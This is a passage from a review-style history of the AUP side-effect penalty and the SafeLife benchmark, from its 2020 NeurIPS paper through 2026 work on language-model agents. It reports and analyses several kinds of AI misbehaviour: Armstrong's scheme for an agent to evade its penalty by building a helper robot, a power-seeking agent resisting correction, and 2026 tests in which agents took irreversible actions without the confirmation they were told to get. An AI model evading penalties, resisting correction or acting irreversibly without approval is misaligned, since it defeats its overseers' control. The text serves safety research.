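The sweep drew the most technical criticism. Encoders with more outputs gave rewards that were harder to learn, so Reviewer 2 argued that nobody could separate the effect of a richer auxiliary reward from the effect of a badly trained Q-function. The final paper reports this difficulty but does not resolve it. Reviewer 3 doubted the explanation that AUP got worse with more levels because PPO generalises poorly, since the plain PPO agent barely got worse. The final version replaces that explanation with the speculation that a single number may be too little to encode many levels.

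Reviewer 2 also found it suspicious that AUP's default side effect score in the sweep was about zero, when the learning curves for the same settings were visibly above zero. The authors answered that the sweep had used only the last episode and the curves a rolling average. Once they averaged the sweep over 100 episodes and more seeds, the zero became 2.19. Other results changed too, as a comparison with the June text by Turner and colleagues shows:

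| Result, relative to PPO | June 2020 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | 3 | 18 |
| Append-still-easy, side effects | Under 5% | 27.8% |
| Append-still, episode length | About half | About 165% |
| Append-spawn, reward | 131% | 111% |
| Append-spawn, side effects | 46% | 39% |
| Sweep at default settings, reward | 117% | 98% |
| Sweep at default settings, side effects | None | 52% |

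Most of AUP's results looked worse with more data, and the result for episode length on append-still reversed. Only the side-effect result on append-spawn improved. The main finding, that AUP caused less damage than PPO on every task, still held, but the early estimates of the difference were much too high. Reviewers 2 and 5 had also found little novelty in applying an existing method to an existing environment. After discussion, the meta-review called the empirical results significant and novel and recommended acceptance.

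### Whether safety cost performance

Wainwright and Eckersley had observed that their one simple penalty "almost always reduces agent performance". The post that launched SafeLife had made the stronger claim that a loss of performance was necessary unless the task already favoured safety. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of optimal policies but not of learned ones.

By definition, no agent can earn more primary reward than one that maximises it, so a penalty can at best leave that agent's reward unchanged. Real agents fall well short of this maximum, so a penalty that happens to help them learn can raise their reward. AUP earned more than PPO on two tasks, about the same on one and less on one, which shows that a side effect penalty need not reduce primary reward much.

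However, this is weak evidence that agents can be made safer without losing reward. The gain on append-still-easy became a 2% loss in the sweep, and the 11% gain on append-spawn comes from four curricula that differed widely. Raising AUP's λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut side effects by 55%, but it also cut reward by 61%. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, which Wainwright co-wrote later in 2020, reports a similar trade-off for other penalties in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues expected AUP to reduce performance in some applications, and warned that developers might then cut corners on safety to stay competitive.

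## Reception and later work, late 2020 to 2026

NeurIPS selected the paper for a spotlight presentation, and in December 2020 Turner wrote about it on TurnTrout, a personal website. Turner had expected AUP to work in larger environments but thought it would take more engineering than it did. Others had expected it to become impractical. Even so, Turner remained "somewhat pessimistic" about using impact measures, meaning AUP and similar penalties, to restrain artificial general intelligence.

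### Reasons for and against impact measures

This pessimism predated the SafeLife experiments. In 2019, Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner responded by starting a thread, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, and opened it with a list of objections thought up in five minutes.

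Several of the objections concern competition. A penalty adds computing time and lengthens training, which gives developers under pressure a reason to weaken it or leave it out. The problem is worst if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, which is also when a penalty would be most useful. In that case, the first developer to allow too much impact "ends the game". In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner compared the penalty weight to a knob that many firms can turn independently, and expected one of them to turn it too far. AUP's modest overhead in SafeLife helps with the objection about computing and training time. It doesn't help much with this one, because a developer who wants an agent to do more has to let it change more, even if the penalty takes little computing time.

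Paul Christiano, whom Turner quoted at length, raised another objection. Christiano expected AI to make the world change faster and faster until people could no longer follow or steer it. People would then want AI to help them negotiate agreements and reform institutions, which are large changes. Christiano therefore doubted that the terrible outcomes involve more "objective impact" than the intended ones. Low impact would matter most if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and feared doing it by accident, which Christiano thought quite unlikely. This objection applies even to a perfect impact measure.

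Turner made the opposing case in another post on TurnTrout. The aim, that the agent should achieve its goal without becoming more able to achieve it, is simple to state. Design changes had fixed earlier problems with AUP, so they might fix later ones too. There are also many ways to measure power, because most goals benefit from the same resources, and only one of these measures has to work. Still, Turner saw a decent chance that no simple, airtight version exists. The SafeLife experiments offer little support for using the agent's own goal in the penalty, since AUP did not protect green patterns when the primary reward was also the auxiliary reward. However, that test looked at damage to fragile patterns, not at the gains in power that Turner's proposal was meant to limit.

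Turner was most excited about "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, people had long used analogies with animals to argue about whether intelligent machines would seek power. Turner's work turned this into the mathematical question of whether most reward functions make it optimal to reach states from which an agent could achieve many different goals. This benefit does not require anyone to use an impact measure on a real system.

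### Building a second agent

An agent might also find a way around the penalty. In early 2020, before the SafeLife paper, Stuart Armstrong's *Appendix* described how an agent could do this by building a second agent.

In Armstrong's example, an agent earns its reward by getting to a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. If it reaches one of the teleporters along the wall, it can jump anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the agent can't reach without teleporting. If this reward is 100 and γ is 0.97, the agent's Q-value for it is about 91.3 when the agent is two moves from a teleporter and about 94.1 when it is one move away. The penalty for moving closer is therefore about 2.8 times λ. If the penalty is large enough, the agent zigzags along the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest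 teleporter.

If the agent can build a robot from materials within reach, it can do so without penalty because it stays two moves from a teleporter throughout. The agent then stands still forever, which AUP never penalizes. The robot has no penalty for increasing its own power, so it walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. Armstrong argued that the robot can avoid triggering the agent's penalty, even though a powerful helper might otherwise increase the agent's abilities, by committing in advance to help or hinder the agent just enough to keep the agent's Q-value constant.

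In his reply, Turner called this the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". A commenter said that Armstrong had given the agent extra actions without saying so, such as programming the robot and sending it requests. Armstrong answered that an agent that can manipulate anything in the squares around it already has those actions.

The agent in SafeLife can walk, push crates, and create or destroy neighbouring cells, but it can't build another agent that acts for it. The AUP agent's good behaviour there is therefore no evidence that a more capable agent would avoid using this loophole. The loophole matters more for an agent that can write and run software, since that agent could start a second one with a few lines of code.

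### Whose abilities the penalty protects

In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked why AUP measures the robot's abilities. If a robot breaks someone's vase, the harm is that the owner no longer has a vase, whatever the robot might have wanted to do with it. Turner replied that the robot's abilities are much easier to measure, because its designers know which actions it can take and nobody has a similar list for a human. People's losses are also limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. But that argument assumes that the robot's abilities track people's, which Turner acknowledged isn't always true.

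An agent can easily preserve its own options while reducing other people's. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key has lost almost nothing, so AUP would barely penalize it, even though everyone else is locked out. SafeLife contains no other people whose options the agent could restrict, so the 2020 experiments could not detect this kind of harm.

Filan also raised an example from a later paper by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door again. AUP penalizes closing the door because saving the vase changes what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing. The same comparison is useful in other cases, since it gives an agent that has cured a disease no reason to restore the old death rate. Turner did not know how to keep the benefit without the fault. The equivalent in SafeLife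 would be penalizing an agent that has disturbed a green pattern for stopping the damage from spreading.

### Other work in SafeLife

In October 2020, the Partnership on AI opened a public leaderboard for SafeLife, where researchers could submit training runs and people could play the benchmark levels themselves. According to its announcement, *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, AI agents could not come close to the human standard of safety at the time. Turner and colleagues had compared their AUP agents only with other trained agents. An agent that caused half as many side effects as the PPO agent could still cause many more than a careful person would.

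The same month, Santiago Miret, Somdeb Majumdar and Carroll Wainwright published *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*. They trained a task agent on the task reward and a safe agent only on a step-by-step impact signal that SafeLife provides. During training, the task agent also receives a penalty equal to a weight, β, times the distance between the two agents' action probabilities in the same state. If theTASK agent usually steps left where the safe agent almost never would, the distance is large, and training pushes the task agent away from that step.

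This method allows the safe agent to be reused. Miret and colleagues trained one on removing cells from a static board, then used it, without further training, to guide an agent building patterns on a changing board. The guided agent did about as well as one trained with the ordinary reward penalty. When removing cells from changing boards, the agent with the ordinary penalty caused few side effects but failed at the task, whereas all the SARL agents learned it. However, the safe agent may not have learned anything very sophisticated. On a static board, an agent that only has to avoid changes can do so perfectly by standing still, and that behavior would transfer to any task.

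It is tempting to compare SARL's scores with AUP's, but the experiments were too different:

| | AUP, main comparison | SARL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the safety signal | A Q-function learned from game screens | SafeLife's own impact signal |
| Levels used for evaluation | The training levels | 100 levels not used in training |
| Agent reported | Every trained agent, averaged | The best version found during training |
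| Task score | Reward | Fraction of the possible reward |

SARL had an easier source of information but harder levels. Its authors also gave it an advantage by picking the best version of each agent using the same 100 levels on which they reported its results. They did not run AUP. They considered the two methods complementary, since SARL works with any measure of side effects and the AUP penalty could in principle train the safe agent.

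### Acting before the true goal is known

Researchers still had no agreed definition of the problem that side effect penalties were meant to solve. In 2022, Turner and colleagues proposed one. In their definition, an agent starts without knowing the true goal, which its designer reveals at some later step. The best agent earns the most true reward over the whole period, both before and after it learns the goal. They compared the agent to a driver with no passenger yet, who should wait somewhere convenient for many likely passengers.

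Their main theorem splits the agent's expected score into two parts. One is the reward it collects before the revelation, averaged over all the goals the designer might have. The other is its average ability to achieve those goals from wherever it is when it finds out which one is right. If the chance of a revelation is the same at every step, p, the agent should maximize this reward until then:

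R′(s) = (1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average optimal value from s

The discount factor also falls, from γ to (1 − p)γ. Future value counts about a hundredth as much as immediate reward when p is 0.01, and about a ninth as much when p is 0.1. The sooner the designers expect to correct the agent, the more weight the agent should give to keeping its options open. This gives a rough interpretation to the penalty weight λ, which was previously only a parameter to tune.

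However, the theorem doesn't show that AUP is the right penalty. R′ rewards an agent for gaining abilities, while AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. The authors warned that a power-seeking agent might stop people from correcting it. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can't influence when the revelation comes. They did not derive AUP or any other existing method as a solution, and they called the choice of baseline and of the absolute value "more of an art than a science".

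They needed exact values for arbitrary goals to test the definition, so they reused two of the 2019 gridworlds, "Options" (the crate and the corner) and "Damage" (the pacing human). They compared AUP with an agent that followed the optimal policy for the stated task, and revealed the true goal after ten steps. The numbers below, except in the first row, are AUP's advantage in total discounted reward.

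| True goal | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Random goals: average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random goals: median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal square without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that goal | −2 | −20 |

With γ at 0.996, a random goal can be worth at most 250, so an average advantage of 15.59 is about 6% of the maximum. The authors were not surprised by the large advantages of 472 and 495, since they had designed AUP to pass these levels. In the last row, where the true goal was to cause the side effect, the AUP agent lost very little because it could still cause it. In "Damage", AUP had no advantage on a typical random goal, and the authors did not know why. They also tried a penalty without the absolute value, which led to the same behaviour in both levels, so these experiments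 can't show whether penalizing gains in ability is a good idea.

### What a reward does

Turner later stopped thinking of rewards as goals. In a note added to the TurnTrout post about the SafeLife paper, Turner calls that view a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. In Turner's later view, the reward determines the size and direction of these adjustments, and the trained agent need not want the reward or even represent it.

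This changes the explanation for the 2020 paper's results but not the measurements, which showed that agents trained with the penalty disturbed fewer green cells. The training program computed the penalty, and the finished agent does not compute it when choosing an action. It would be safer to say that training strengthened habits of avoiding certain disturbances than that the agent tries to preserve its abilities. Theorems about optimal agents may then have little bearing on this one, and its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on how those habits carry over. The main comparison did not test that, because it evaluated agents on their training levels.

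In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that people could have a formula for how an agent should weigh its task against its impact without knowing how to train an advanced AI to care about that trade-off. They thought the top technical challenge in alignment was reliably instilling any chosen motive in an AI.

Turner's verdict on the earlier work became harsher in 2022. The dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), still described AUP as scaling to complex environments "without sacrificing performance on the intended task", which overstates the results for append-still. In a later retrospective on TurnTrout, Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning AGI and regretted not having stopped work on impact measures much earlier, but still found it cool that preserving one random objective could produce cautious behaviour. Turner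 admitted that the new ideas about alignment raised no specific objection to AUP, and suspected that having a new source of hope had simply made it easier to admit how little hope there was for AUP.

### Language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

Writing on TurnTrout in October 2024, Turner looked back on this work. Between 2018 and 2021, Turner had expected a longer path to AGI, through real-world robots and reinforcement learning. Instead, AI had learned language and universal concepts. Worrying about a robot that breaks vases to clean the floor faster now seemed "quaint" to Turner, because a robot running on a language model would know that its owner wanted the vases intact and would probably break one only through clumsiness.

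A point in Turner's own dissertation weakens that argument: an AI may know perfectly well what people want and still not do it. In 2024, Turner suggested that AUP might still help train language-model agents to check with their users before doing something drastic. The penalty's Q-values could come from a value head, an extra output that predicts future reward. Turner added that asking the agent to check in might work just as well. The largest AUP experiment on the page was still the one in SafeLife. A paper from May 2026 adapted the AUP penalty to language-model agents.

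Recent evidence suggests that instructions alone do not always prevent side effects. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested small models that manage calendars, email and online shopping. The instructions told the models to get confirmation before any irreversible action, but the untrained Qwen3-4B made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation in one set of tests. Larger models make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

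Their solution is to label every tool by whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check whether the agent asked for confirmation before each irreversible one. After training on examples of good behaviour, Qwen3-4B completed 99% of familiar tasks, up from 53%, and 81% of a harder set with new kinds of tasks, up from 52%. Its tendency to ask for confirmation carried over only partly to new tools.

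AUP was meant to avoid this kind of labelling, but the labels can capture harms that AUP would probably miss. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as irreversible because other people will have read it, even though the sender's mailbox has only gained a message. After sending it, the agent can still do almost everything it could before, so a penalty based on its own abilities would be close to zero.

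In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare what the agent does with a world in which it does not act, as AUP does, but they measure how good each outcome is for humans. An agent is harmful if it does worse than this baseline, so even a robot that knocks over a vase counts as harmful. To distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe, they add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. The closer an agent brings the outcome's value to that point, the more of the benefits of past human activity it has undone. The definition is a tool for theoretical analysis. Using it as a training penalty would require the true reward function, which AUP was designed to do without.
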